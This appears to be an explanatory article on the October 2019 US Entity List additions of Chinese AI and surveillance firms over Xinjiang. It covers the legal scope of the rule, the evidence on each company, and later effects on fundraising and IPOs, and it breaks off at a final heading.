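# The October 2019 US Entity List additions of Chinese AI and surveillance firms

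## What the October 2019 rule did and whom it covered

On 9 October 2019 the US Department of Commerce added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which specified exports require a licence. Twenty were police bodies and eight were technology companies. The department accused all 28 of taking part in the repression of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region in the far north-west of China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, made the additions in an eight-page rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

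Of the eight companies, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop image-recognition software, mainly for recognising faces. iFlytek specialises in speech recognition. Hikvision, which is state-owned, and Dahua make surveillance cameras and recorders. Meiya Pico sells digital forensics tools that investigators use to extract data from phones and computers. Yixin, a technology company also called Ecguard, is much less well known than the other seven.

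### The count of 28

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 entities, only eight of which were companies. The other 20 were government bodies: the Public Security Bureau of Xinjiang's regional government, 18 of its subordinate bureaus, and the Xinjiang Police College, a subordinate institute. The subordinate bureaus are the police authorities of places such as Urumqi, Kashgar and Aksu, plus that of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs towns and farms in the region.

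BIS also made different findings about the two groups. It found that the police bodies "are engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests, and that the companies "are enabling" those activities. The rule contains no finding that the companies detained anyone. The difference had no legal consequence, since all 28 entries carry the same restrictions.

The entries for four of the companies (Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin) list addresses in Xinjiang, including one in Kashgar for Meiya Pico. The entries for SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek list only addresses elsewhere in China. The addresses prove little about what each company did, but they are one of the few ways the rule distinguishes between the companies.

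### How the committee decided

The End-User Review Committee makes decisions about the Entity List. It consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove a party or modify its entry, so one department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

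To list a party, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This is an administrative standard, far lower than the standard of proof in a criminal case. BIS published none of the facts behind its decision. In one sentence covering all 28 parties, it wrote that they "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance. The rule lists no contract, product or incident for any of the eight companies, so it does not explain what SenseTime or iFlytek, for example, did in Xinjiang.

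The companies did not get a hearing beforehand. US law exempts Entity List rules from the usual notice and public comment, and this one took effect on the day it was published. Only shipments already on their way to a port of export could proceed under the earlier rules.

Baker McKenzie (2019), a law firm, wrote that BIS had apparently never before listed companies over alleged human rights abuses "not otherwise involving items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that BIS enforces. The firm meant that BIS had accused these companies of abuses without accusing them of misusing American goods. BIS still formally tied the measure to American goods, because its stated purpose was to prevent items under its jurisdiction from being used in the abuses. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* records that observers had widely expected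 the move since May 2019, when BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei. BIS later wrote the human rights ground into its criteria. Wang's *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* reports that in March 2023, when BIS listed five Xinjiang subsidiaries of Hikvision, it confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide was a policy interest that could justify a listing.

### What needed a licence

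From 9 October 2019, anyone supplying one of the 28 listed entities with an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) first needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere in the world, foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign products made directly with particular US technology or software.

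Most everyday goods subject to the EAR fall into a residual class, EAR99, and can be exported to most buyers in China without a licence. After the listing, exports of even these goods to the listed firms required a licence. An American office chair bound for Megvii's headquarters would need one, as would an American server.

The licence requirement applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user, so selling through a distributor does not avoid it. It also applies to non-American suppliers. A Singaporean firm that re-exports a US-made chip to Dahua needs the same licence as the US manufacturer, as does a firm in China that transfers the chip to Dahua within the country. The requirement covers technology as well as goods. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019) points out that an engineer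 who discloses controlled know-how to a listed company's representative needs a licence wherever they meet.

BIS reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to grant them. It also withdrew all licence exceptions, which normally let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence.

BIS reviews applications for a few kinds of goods case by case instead of presuming denial. These are mostly detectors for explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, along with related software and protective equipment, including consumer and medical products that protect against such agents. BIS's rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (22 July 2020) extended case-by-case review to items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease, in response to the Covid-19 pandemic. These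 exceptions are of little use to a company that wants processors for training face-recognition software.

### What the rule left alone

The Entity List is an export control that restricts what goes to a listed company, so under this rule an American retailer could still buy Hikvision cameras and an American fund could still buy SenseTime shares. The Treasury Department, using separate powers, later barred US persons from buying the publicly traded securities of some of the same companies.

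Listed companies could also still read American research papers and download openly published American code. The EAR does not cover published information and software or the results of fundamental research, with some exceptions for encryption.

The other large exception was foreign-made goods outside the EAR. A foreign-made product bound for China generally becomes subject to the EAR when controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, a US part counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence to go to the country of destination. The seller may not use Part 744 of the regulations, which contains the Entity List, to decide this, so an uncontrolled part stays uncontrolled even if the Chinese customer is listed.

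The seller calculates the percentage by dividing the market value of the controlled US content by the market value of the finished product. For example, two models of video recorder made in Malaysia might each be on sale to Hikvision for $1,000.

| | Recorder A | Recorder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All US-made parts | $400 | $400 |
| US-made parts that need a licence for China | $200 | $260 |
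| Controlled US content | 20% | 26% |
| Subject to the EAR? | No | Yes |
| Licence needed to sell it to Hikvision? | No | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

American parts make up 40 percent of both recorders, but only the controlled parts count toward the threshold. A recorder with exactly $250 of controlled parts would still fall outside the EAR, because the controlled content has to exceed 25 percent. A US part can therefore need a licence when shipped alone but not when built into a recorder. Suppose $200 of the parts in recorder A is an ordinary US processor that needs no licence for China. The Malaysian firm can sell Hikvision the recorder with the processor inside, but it needs a licence to ship Hikvision the same processor as a spare part, because a US-made item is subject to the EAR wherever it is.

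Some products have no threshold, so any amount of the relevant US content is enough. These include items with certain US military-grade components and, for a group of countries that includes China, foreign-made computers above a set performance level that contain certain controlled US chips. The threshold therefore helps makers of simple recorders more than makers of powerful computers. Sellers calculate the US content themselves, and BIS requires an advance report only for technology, not physical goods.

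### Legally separate firms and the SenseTime entry

A listing applies to the party that BIS names and does not automatically extend to subsidiaries, parents or sister companies that are separate legal entities. Covington told clients this in October 2019, and added the standard warning that exporters must make sure an unlisted affiliate is not a front for the listed company. Most large technology companies consist of dozens of legal entities, so a listing's reach depends heavily on which of them BIS names.

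The October 2019 rule listed SenseTime as "Sense Time", in two words, with one address in a science park in Beijing's Haidian district. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), which took effect on 5 June 2020 and also listed nine more Chinese parties over Xinjiang, changed the name to Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd. and kept "Sense Time" as one of two aliases. The address and the restrictions stayed the same. Modifying an entry requires a unanimous vote, so every department that took part in the decision must have agreed to the change. The bureau gave no reason for it.

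In August 2021, SenseTime filed a prospectus for a share sale in Hong Kong. It disclosed that its lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, had concluded that the restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime and left the rest of the group free to deal with US suppliers. The company told investors that the addition to the Entity List had had no material adverse impact on its business. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the surveillance-industry publication IPVM first spotted the passage.

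Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* called this a narrow interpretation and said it was unclear whether the Commerce Department had intended it. BIS had described its change as "adding an additional name", which suggests a longer list of targets. In ordinary speech "SenseTime" means the whole group, so an exporter who searched the list for that name would still find it.

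The legal text, though, seems to favor the lawyers' reading. An alias on the Entity List helps exporters identify the listed party and does not add a second one. If the listed party is Beijing SenseTime, then "Sense Time" is another name for that company, and under the general practice on separate firms, the listing would not extend to other SenseTime companies. The Commerce Department did not object to this reading when Axios asked about it. Its spokesperson referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List" and said that the department continually reviews whether to add other parties. The spokesperson did not endorse the lawyers' reading, however, and what BIS meant in June 2020 remains unknown.

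The listing may have hurt the SenseTime group even though it formally covered only Beijing SenseTime. That subsidiary was not a minor unit, as it owned 68 of the 100 patents that the prospectus described as material to the business. Axios could not establish how the group divided its operations between Beijing SenseTime and the other subsidiaries. IPVM found that the copyright notice on the group's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021 and Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day of the filing. The company said that it had applied export compliance measures across the group "in abundance of caution".

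BIS edited Hikvision's entry in the same rule and in the same way, making Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd. the new heading and "Hikvision" the alias. That company is the group's parent, whose shares trade in Shenzhen, so the edit attached the restrictions to the top of the Hikvision group but to a subsidiary in the SenseTime group. Hikvision's subsidiaries were legally separate from the listed parent, which helps to explain why BIS listed five of them by name in 2023.

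### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS moved to close the gap for every listed company. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any firm in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If Hikvision held 30 percent of a joint venture and Dahua 20 percent, exports to the venture would need licences as if BIS had listed it, and so would exports to any company in which the venture held half the shares. An exporter who knew that a listed party had a stake but could not find out its size would need a licence.

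This would have affected Hikvision much more than SenseTime. All of Hikvision's majority-owned subsidiaries outside the United States would have come under the restrictions. According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions research, the rule covers a listed party's subsidiaries but not its unlisted parents. It would therefore have covered Beijing SenseTime's own subsidiaries, but not the group's parent or the sister companies that the parent owns through other channels. The 2020 name change therefore still matters under the tougher rule.

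The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, from 29 September to 10 November 2025, and a temporary general licence exempted some trade with US-allied countries during that time. Washington then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal in which Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The suspension covers affiliates of listed parties everywhere, not only Chinese ones. During the suspension the old test applies, and the restrictions reach only the listed parties themselves and units, such as branches, that are not legally distinct from them, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

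The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, and BIS filed the extension four days before the suspension ran out. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled the extension in September, citing talks on a broader deal with China. As of early December 2026, a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed company is therefore outside the restrictions unless BIS has listed it separately or it acts as a front.

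### Which of the eight are still listed

All eight companies were on the Entity List in July 2020, when BIS revised each company's entry to add the exception for infectious disease. Listed parties can request removal, and BIS estimates that the paperwork takes about 15 hours, but removal requires a unanimous vote and a new rule in the Federal Register. There is no sign of such a rule for any of the eight, so all of them are probably still listed in late 2026, though SenseTime's listing covers only its Beijing subsidiary. BIS amends the list often, so an exporter would still have to check the current text.

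## Evidence on the companies' role in Xinjiang

The Bureau of Industry and Security accused the eight companies as a group of enabling the repression in Xinjiang and published no evidence about any one of them. Evidence about individual companies comes from contracts, software, leaked files and press reports. It is strong for Hikvision and Dahua, mixed for SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Meiya Pico, and very thin for Yitu and Yixin.

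The conduct of the police is much better documented. They use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that pools data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a list of detainees from Aksu, in western Xinjiang. One woman was on the list because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. The China Cables are leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. According to one bulletin in them, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps.

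It is harder to establish who supplied the equipment and what the suppliers knew.

### Contracts with the Xinjiang authorities

In 2017 Hikvision entered into five projects with Xinjiang's security authorities. Healy, in *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, a 2022 paper for the trade publication IPVM, gives these details:

| Project | Value | What it included | Hikvision operates it until |
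| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urumqi high-tech zone | $73 million | About 30,000 cameras, police checkpoints, drones | 2028 |
| Yutian County | $58 million | Police "safe city" system, surveillance of mosques and a camp | 2034 |
| Lop County | $55 million | Regional surveillance system, video analysis centre | Not stated |
| Pishan County | $53 million | Mass facial recognition, surveillance of mosques and a camp | 2040 |
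| Moyu County | $46 million | About 35,000 cameras, face recognition at all 967 mosques, surveillance of a camp | 2035 |

Healy puts the total at about $275 million, slightly less than the sum of the individual figures. IPVM and Hikvision have a hostile relationship, and Hikvision has accused the publication of bullying and undeclared lobbying. But Hikvision lists the projects in its own financial filings, so IPVM is not the only source for their existence.

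Dahua's contracts were larger. IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* counts nearly $1 billion across five projects, including $686 million for Yarkant County, which has about 850,000 people. Dahua agreed to spend a year building a surveillance network and police stations there and nine years operating them. In Qiemo County, Dahua and a local firm, Leon Technology, won a $61 million project that included "WiFi sniffers", devices that log the identifying addresses of nearby phones. The contract values probably overstate what Dahua built, since the company disclosed that the Yarkant project had stopped about halfway during a government crackdown on debt. IPVM found no evidence that Dahua directly supplied the camps or the IJOP.

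A contract can show what a company agreed to build and for whom, but not whether the police detained a particular person because of a particular camera. The operating terms matter most because Hikvision's main defence is that it only makes the equipment. In 2019 it told Reuters that it did not know where or how its products were being used. Two years later it told Fraser Sampson, then the UK's surveillance camera commissioner, that operational matters were outside its remit. Sampson replied that in Xinjiang they were "expressly within the company's contractual remit", and judging by the contract terms, he seems to have been right.

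Hikvision's other defence is a legal review by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, whom it hired in 2019 to examine the five projects. He concluded that Hikvision had not entered into them "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses" and had not acted in wilful disregard. In this excerpt, Prosper addresses Hikvision's intent and knowledge but does not dispute that it took on the projects. According to Healy, Hikvision has released no other part of the report, so outsiders cannot check what evidence Prosper saw. The ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund looked at the same five projects, gave weight to their operating periods of 11 to 21 years, and recommended that the fund sell its shares in Hikvision. Hikvision told the council that it was a misunderstanding to think the company knew what went on in the camps.

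A BBC investigation in 2019 and a travel blogger's video in 2021 showed Hikvision cameras at detention sites. Anyone can buy a Hikvision camera, so their presence alone would prove little, but it is consistent with the contracts. Ovalbek Turdakun, a former detainee, told Axios that during his ten months in detention, guards watched his cell around the clock through Hikvision cameras and gave orders over loudspeakers, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

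The evidence on a Hikvision research institute in Urumqi is weaker. IPVM found a map of research centres on Hikvision's website that included one in Xinjiang. It also found advertisements for jobs labelling images at a paramilitary police camp, which were open only to Han Chinese. Hikvision removed the map and said that no such institute existed and that the jobs were for commercial work. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021), Healy wrote that it was unclear which projects the jobs were for. In his 2022 paper, he stated as fact that Hikvision runs a centre at the camp, but the advertisements cannot prove this.

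### Software that detects Uighurs

Chinese police asked for this software openly. A tender from Yulin, in southern China, required face recognition that could tell "Uyghur" from "Han", and Healy found similar wording in tenders from Jiangsu and Gansu. Hikvision co-wrote at least three official surveillance standards that include ethnicity as an attribute for systems to record. The standards do not specify which ethnicity, but Healy infers that they mean Uighurs, which the tenders make plausible.

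The New York Times brought the practice to wide attention in April 2019. Its reporters spoke to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, procurement records and advertising. According to The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*, which summarised the investigation, almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, the authorities screened residents 500,000 times in about a month to check whether they were Uighurs. The Times named five companies that worked on the technology: Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. All except CloudWalk were among the eight companies BIS listed that October.

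The official charge concerns abuses in Xinjiang, but much of this evidence comes from elsewhere. A company's sale of a racial profiling tool to police in Sanmenxia, for example, shows that it was willing to build one, but doesn't show that the tool reached Xinjiang.

In November 2019, a month after the listing, IPVM found that Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera that could recognise ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with at least 90 percent accuracy. Hikvision had told the New York Times earlier that year that it began phasing out such features in 2018, but a 2020 product page for a data server still included minority detection. A Dahua software kit offered a "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" label, and a company document from December 2019 described "real-time Uyghur warnings" for police. Dahua deleted the kit from its website after it was discovered.

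The comparable evidence for SenseTime is a patent application from July 2019, which gives the example of searching for a middle-aged Uighur man with sunglasses and a beard. Patents are weaker evidence than product manuals, because companies patent many things they never sell.

### The police app and the correction about Megvii

Part of the evidence about Megvii involves a mistake. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that Xinjiang officials use to communicate with the IJOP, and it later hired Cure53, a German security firm, to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, which Human Rights Watch published in May 2019, describes the findings. The app prompts officials to record details such as a person's height and car colour, and to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number. It also flags 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

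The researchers could see what the app was built to do but not the data in it, because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers. The app's developer was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor and Hikvision's controlling shareholder.

Human Rights Watch originally reported that the app used face recognition from Face++, a Megvii product, to check people against their identity photos. Just before publication, Megvii denied any relationship with the IJOP. On 27 May it told Human Rights Watch that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code was in the app's log-in function and did not work. It published a correction and removed Face++ from its recommendations, but stood by the rest of the report (BloombergQuint,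 *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*).

The correction establishes only that Megvii did not power face recognition in the November 2017 version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined. It does not rule out dealings between Megvii and the app's makers. Megvii told reporters that CETC held a Face++ licence for e-government services such as paying bills, according to the Press Herald. That licence may explain how the Face++ code got into the app, but nobody has shown that it does.

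Other evidence against Megvii does not depend on the app. A confidential Huawei report from January 2018, which IPVM found on Huawei's website, records a joint test of Megvii's face recognition on Huawei's video system. A "Uyghur alarm" was among the functions that passed. Healy treats the test as proof that the two companies validated the feature. The report is hard to read any other way, but it does not identify a customer in Xinjiang.

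### SenseTime's two joint ventures

SenseTime told Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, that its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices", and it denies doing business with security forces in Xinjiang. The evidence against the company comes mainly from two joint ventures, both of which it left before the listing.

SenseNets, a face-recognition company, was a venture with the video surveillance firm NetPosa. In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, revealed that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet for months. The database tracked the locations of more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, by Hawkins's account, and labelled 28 percent of them, or roughly 730,000, as Uighurs. Reports at the time put the total at more than 2.5 million.

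SenseTime had sold its 49 percent stake in July 2018, citing "business considerations". Caixin Global's *Shenzhen Facial Recognition Firm Remains Silent After Major Data Leak Revealed* (2019) notes that Gevers's foundation warned SenseNets about the breach that same month. The database held people's locations over the previous 24 hours, so the tracking that Gevers publicised took place after SenseTime had left. However, SenseTime had co-founded SenseNets in 2015 and owned nearly half of it for three years.

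The second venture is harder to reconcile with the denial. In November 2017 SenseTime set up Tangli Technology, a "smart policing" company, with Leon, which also worked with Dahua in Qiemo. SenseTime held 51 percent. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had sold its stake to Leon, which said that Tangli would continue operating and that its research team had mastered the key technologies. The US Treasury later alleged that Leon helped build the IJOP. For more than a year, SenseTime was therefore the majority owner of a business created with a major Xinjiang surveillance supplier to sell to the police, though this does not prove that SenseTime's software ran in a Xinjiang police station. Selling the stake did not protect SenseTime from being listed, because the legal standard covers past involvement.

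### iFlytek, Meiya Pico, Yitu and Yixin

Human Rights Watch (2017) found that iFlytek was the designated supplier of voice collection systems to police in Xinjiang and in Anhui, its home province. Police use the systems to record a person's "voice pattern" and link it to their identity number. An office in the Xinjiang city of Bole reported 14 new systems in 2016 for collecting information on migrants. Passport applicants in Xinjiang also had to give a voice sample. iFlytek claimed on its website that its joint laboratory with the Ministry of Public Security had helped to solve cases in the region. The company did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

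This is good evidence that iFlytek supplied the Xinjiang police, but much weaker evidence that voice recognition led to detentions. One expert told Human Rights Watch that a system at the time could monitor at most 50 phone lines at once for a single voice.

Meiya Pico's tools have a more direct link to the camps. Darren Byler, an anthropologist, interviewed a former police assistant in Xinjiang whose job was to plug a scanner into people's phones. The man said the device showed a red sign when police should detain the phone's owner, and that people flagged this way went to camps. In Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Police Target Muslim Minorities Using Digital Forensics*, Byler identifies the scanner as Meiya Pico's. This is a single witness's account, but it fits the scale of the searches. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that police in Urumqi searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times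 over nine months in 2017 and 2018, though that figure is not limited to searches with Meiya Pico's devices. According to The Record, the US Treasury said in December 2021 that Meiya Pico had developed a tool to transcribe and translate Uighur so that the authorities could scan devices.

Police also use the company's phone-search tools outside Xinjiang. Users elsewhere in China have complained of police installing its MFSocket app during routine stops, and the mobile security firm Lookout (2025) identified a probable successor, Massistant, in samples from 2019 to 2023.

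The case against Yitu rests largely on the New York Times investigation, which concerned Uighur detection across China. There is almost no evidence on Yixin beyond the listing. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned parties, lists addresses for it in Beijing and Urumqi, but no public account seems to explain what it sold or to whom. BIS may have had classified or unpublished evidence on both companies, but outsiders cannot assess it.

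### China's position and the UN assessment

The Chinese government says that the camps were vocational training centres and that surveillance in Xinjiang is necessary to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. There had been real attacks, including a market bombing in Urumqi in 2014, and the government claimed in a March 2019 white paper that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. The problem with this defence is that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the police system flags as suspicious have no clear connection to terrorism, according to Human Rights Watch. Examples include avoiding the front door and using more electricity than normal.

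In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the arbitrary detention of Uighurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may constitute crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment. The assessment concerns what the state did, so it supports the US claim that abuses took place in Xinjiang more than the claim that any particular company was involved in them.

### Trade leverage and AI rivalry as motives

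Matt Sheehan, who writes about US–Chinese technology ties, told Hawkins that many people in China viewed the listing as an attempt to undercut leading Chinese firms "with a gesture to human rights".

The timing gives this some support. The US announced the listing on 7 October 2019, days before senior US and Chinese officials met for trade talks. BIS had already listed Huawei and several Chinese supercomputing organisations that year. The restrictions also cover goods unrelated to surveillance. The evidence does not fully explain which companies BIS chose, since Healy found Uighur detection in software from Alibaba, Kingsoft and Tiandy, none of which BIS listed that October.

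However, 20 of the 28 listed parties were police bodies, and cutting off the Xinjiang Police College does nothing to slow Chinese AI. Two of the companies, Meiya Pico and Yixin, were not leading AI developers. US lawmakers had been proposing Xinjiang-related sanctions well before the October trade talks, and Dahua's investors were already asking about them. If the listing was meant as leverage in the talks, the US did not lift it in return for the first trade deal, which the two countries signed in January 2020. All eight companies were still listed that July.

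US officials probably had mixed motives. The Xinjiang evidence explains most of the names on the list, and rivalry with China may explain why officials were ready to act on that evidence and why they did so that week. This is an inference, because the committee's deliberations are secret. Neither motive would change the fact that the contracts exist or strengthen the case against Yitu.

### Developments since 2023

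The five Hikvision subsidiaries that BIS listed in March 2023 correspond to the five projects of 2017. Wang identifies the first as a company from Luopu, the Chinese name for Lop County, and the others are named after Moyu, Pishan, Yutian and Urumqi. These listings are the closest BIS has come to specifying its objections to Hikvision.

In December 2024 Hikvision announced that it had ended five contracts in Xinjiang, and Dahua then ended five of its own, according to Biometric Update. Dahua gave no reason. The exits came more than five years after the listing, and they do not show whether the cameras are still running or who operates them.

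An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that American technology laid the foundation for China's surveillance apparatus, and that Chinese companies then built on that technology and partly replaced it.

US agencies have treated Hikvision inconsistently. In 2025 the FBI certified a Hikvision fingerprint scanner as meeting the bureau's image-quality standards. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter that July, citing the 2019 listing.

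## Fundraising and stock market listings after the rule

Because the Entity List does not restrict investment, the October 2019 listing could hurt the eight companies' fundraising only indirectly, by making banks, stock exchanges and investors more cautious. The clearest evidence comes from Megvii, Yitu and SenseTime, which were still private in October 2019 and all tried to go public over the next two years. *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019) put their values at the time of the listing at $7.5 billion for SenseTime, $4 billion for Megvii and $2.4 billion for Yitu.

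### Megvii's attempt in Hong Kong

Megvii applied for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, in Hong Kong in late August 2019, about six weeks before it was added to the Entity List. It had raised $750 million that May from a group of investors led by Bank of China's equity arm. Its filing did not give a target for the IPO, but Udemans, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, cites estimates of $500 million to $1 billion.

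After it was added to the Entity List, Megvii said its plans had not changed, and observers expected its shares to start trading at the end of November. It also said projects in Xinjiang accounted for about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. But Goldman Sachs, one of the banks working on the share sale, began reviewing its role, and local investors and activists petitioned the exchange to reject Megvii. In November the exchange's listing committee asked the company for more information. Megvii gave the committee a 600-page document that described its ties to Xinjiang as "minimal", according to Lau (2021), in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*.

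The Hong Kong stock exchange cleared Megvii's IPO application in January 2020, two people with direct knowledge of the decision told Reuters (SCMP, *US-blacklisted Chinese AI firm Megvii cleared for US$500 million Hong Kong IPO*). Being on the Entity List therefore did not legally bar a company from listing in Hong Kong.

Megvii still did not list. Hong Kong gives companies six months to complete an application, and Megvii's six months ran out in February 2020, when the coronavirus had brought many Chinese businesses to a standstill. Udemans also blames the US–China trade war and the protests in Hong Kong for earlier delays. The company had three months to renew the application and planned to do so once it had its 2019 accounts, but in March 2021 it applied to Shanghai's STAR Market instead.

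*China's Megvii kick-starts IPO on Shanghai's Star Market* (Tudor-Ackroyd) links the lapse to the blacklist, which made investment banks and overseas investors likely to stay away. That may be part of the explanation, but it leaves out the exchange's approval and the pandemic. The blacklisting probably hurt the offering by delaying it. The extra questions made Megvii miss its November date, and when approval came, only a few weeks remained, at the start of the pandemic. Whether enough foreign investors would have bought the shares is unknown, because Megvii never set a price.

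The STAR Market, which opened in 2019, was a natural second choice because it accepts companies that do not yet make a profit and its investors are mainly Chinese. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in December 2021 that Megvii was still planning to list there, but the company does not appear to have done so.

### Yitu's withdrawal

Yitu also applied to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, but it suspended the application in March 2021 and later withdrew it. (PYMNTS names a different board, Shenzhen's ChiNext.) The timing does little to suggest that the Entity List was the cause, since Yitu had been on it for more than a year before the suspension. A share sale in Shanghai also does not depend on American banks or buyers, so Yitu's case is weak evidence either way about the list's effect on fundraising.

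### SenseTime's private funding

SenseTime raised money privately at a higher valuation after it was added to the Entity List. According to AVCJ, a private equity trade publication, the company reportedly cut its target valuation from $10 billion to $8.5 billion during 2020, amid doubts about whether the prospects of AI start-ups justified such prices. But the round reportedly closed at the end of the year at a valuation of $12 billion, 60 percent higher than in October 2019.

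State-backed financial institutions and local government investment vehicles were among the investors. State money was already flowing into these companies before they were added to the Entity List. Bank of China's equity arm had led Megvii's round five months earlier, so the later state investment does not by itself show that the Chinese state stepped in because foreign investors had been scared off.

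Some large foreign shareholders also stayed. When SenseTime filed for its Hong Kong IPO in August 2021, Japan's SoftBank Vision Fund owned 14.88 percent and the American private equity firm Silver Lake owned 3.05 percent. Lau reports that Silver Lake still had about 3 percent that December, more than two years after the Entity List additions, and that Fidelity and Qualcomm, also American, had small stakes.

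### The Treasury investment ban

SenseTime was reportedly considering a $2 billion IPO in August 2021. By December it was offering 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, or about $767 million at the top of the range. American banks did not take part, and Chinese firms handled most of the offering alongside HSBC and Singapore's DBS, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The Entity List is a plausible reason for the American banks' absence, though they may have had others. But small investors had borrowed enough to apply for more than four times the shares set aside for them.

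SenseTime was due to price its shares on Friday 10 December and start trading a week later. That Friday, Human Rights Day, the US Treasury put a SenseTime company on its list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies". US persons may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on this list. The order behind the ban also covers companies in China's surveillance technology sector and their owners, and the Treasury's case against SenseTime concerned surveillance, not weapons. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed software to identify Uighurs and had advertised this ability in patent applications.

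The two measures differ in almost every respect:

| | Entity List | Treasury investment ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run by | Commerce Department (BIS) | Treasury Department |
| What it restricts | Supplying items subject to the EAR | Buying or selling publicly traded securities |
| Who must comply | Anyone supplying such items, in any country | US persons |
| SenseTime company named | Beijing SenseTime | SenseTime Group Limited |
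| In force for SenseTime from | 9 October 2019 | 8 February 2022 |

SenseTime Group Inc., the parent company, was selling the shares in Hong Kong. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary with no traded shares. In a supplemental prospectus on 20 December, SenseTime told investors that, in its lawyers' view, the ban applied only to the named company, so Americans could legally buy the parent's shares and existing American shareholders could keep theirs. The lawyers relied on the Treasury's published guidance. They had read the Entity List just as narrowly.

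On this reading, there were no shares for the ban to cover. Even so, the ban clearly prompted SenseTime to exclude US investors from the IPO as a precaution. The company cited the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US regulations. Its *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021) also warned that the Treasury might add the parent later and that its American shareholders might sell.

Several press accounts are imprecise on these points. Lau describes the Entity List as imposing "import bans", when it restricts exports. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail states that the Treasury's action would prohibit US-based investors from buying SenseTime's shares, which is broader than the lawyers' reading. Park's headline, *'US Sanctions Lifted' SenseTime IPO Resumes*, is wrong. The sale resumed after SenseTime rewrote its prospectus and changed its investors, and the US had not lifted any sanctions.

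### Who bought the shares

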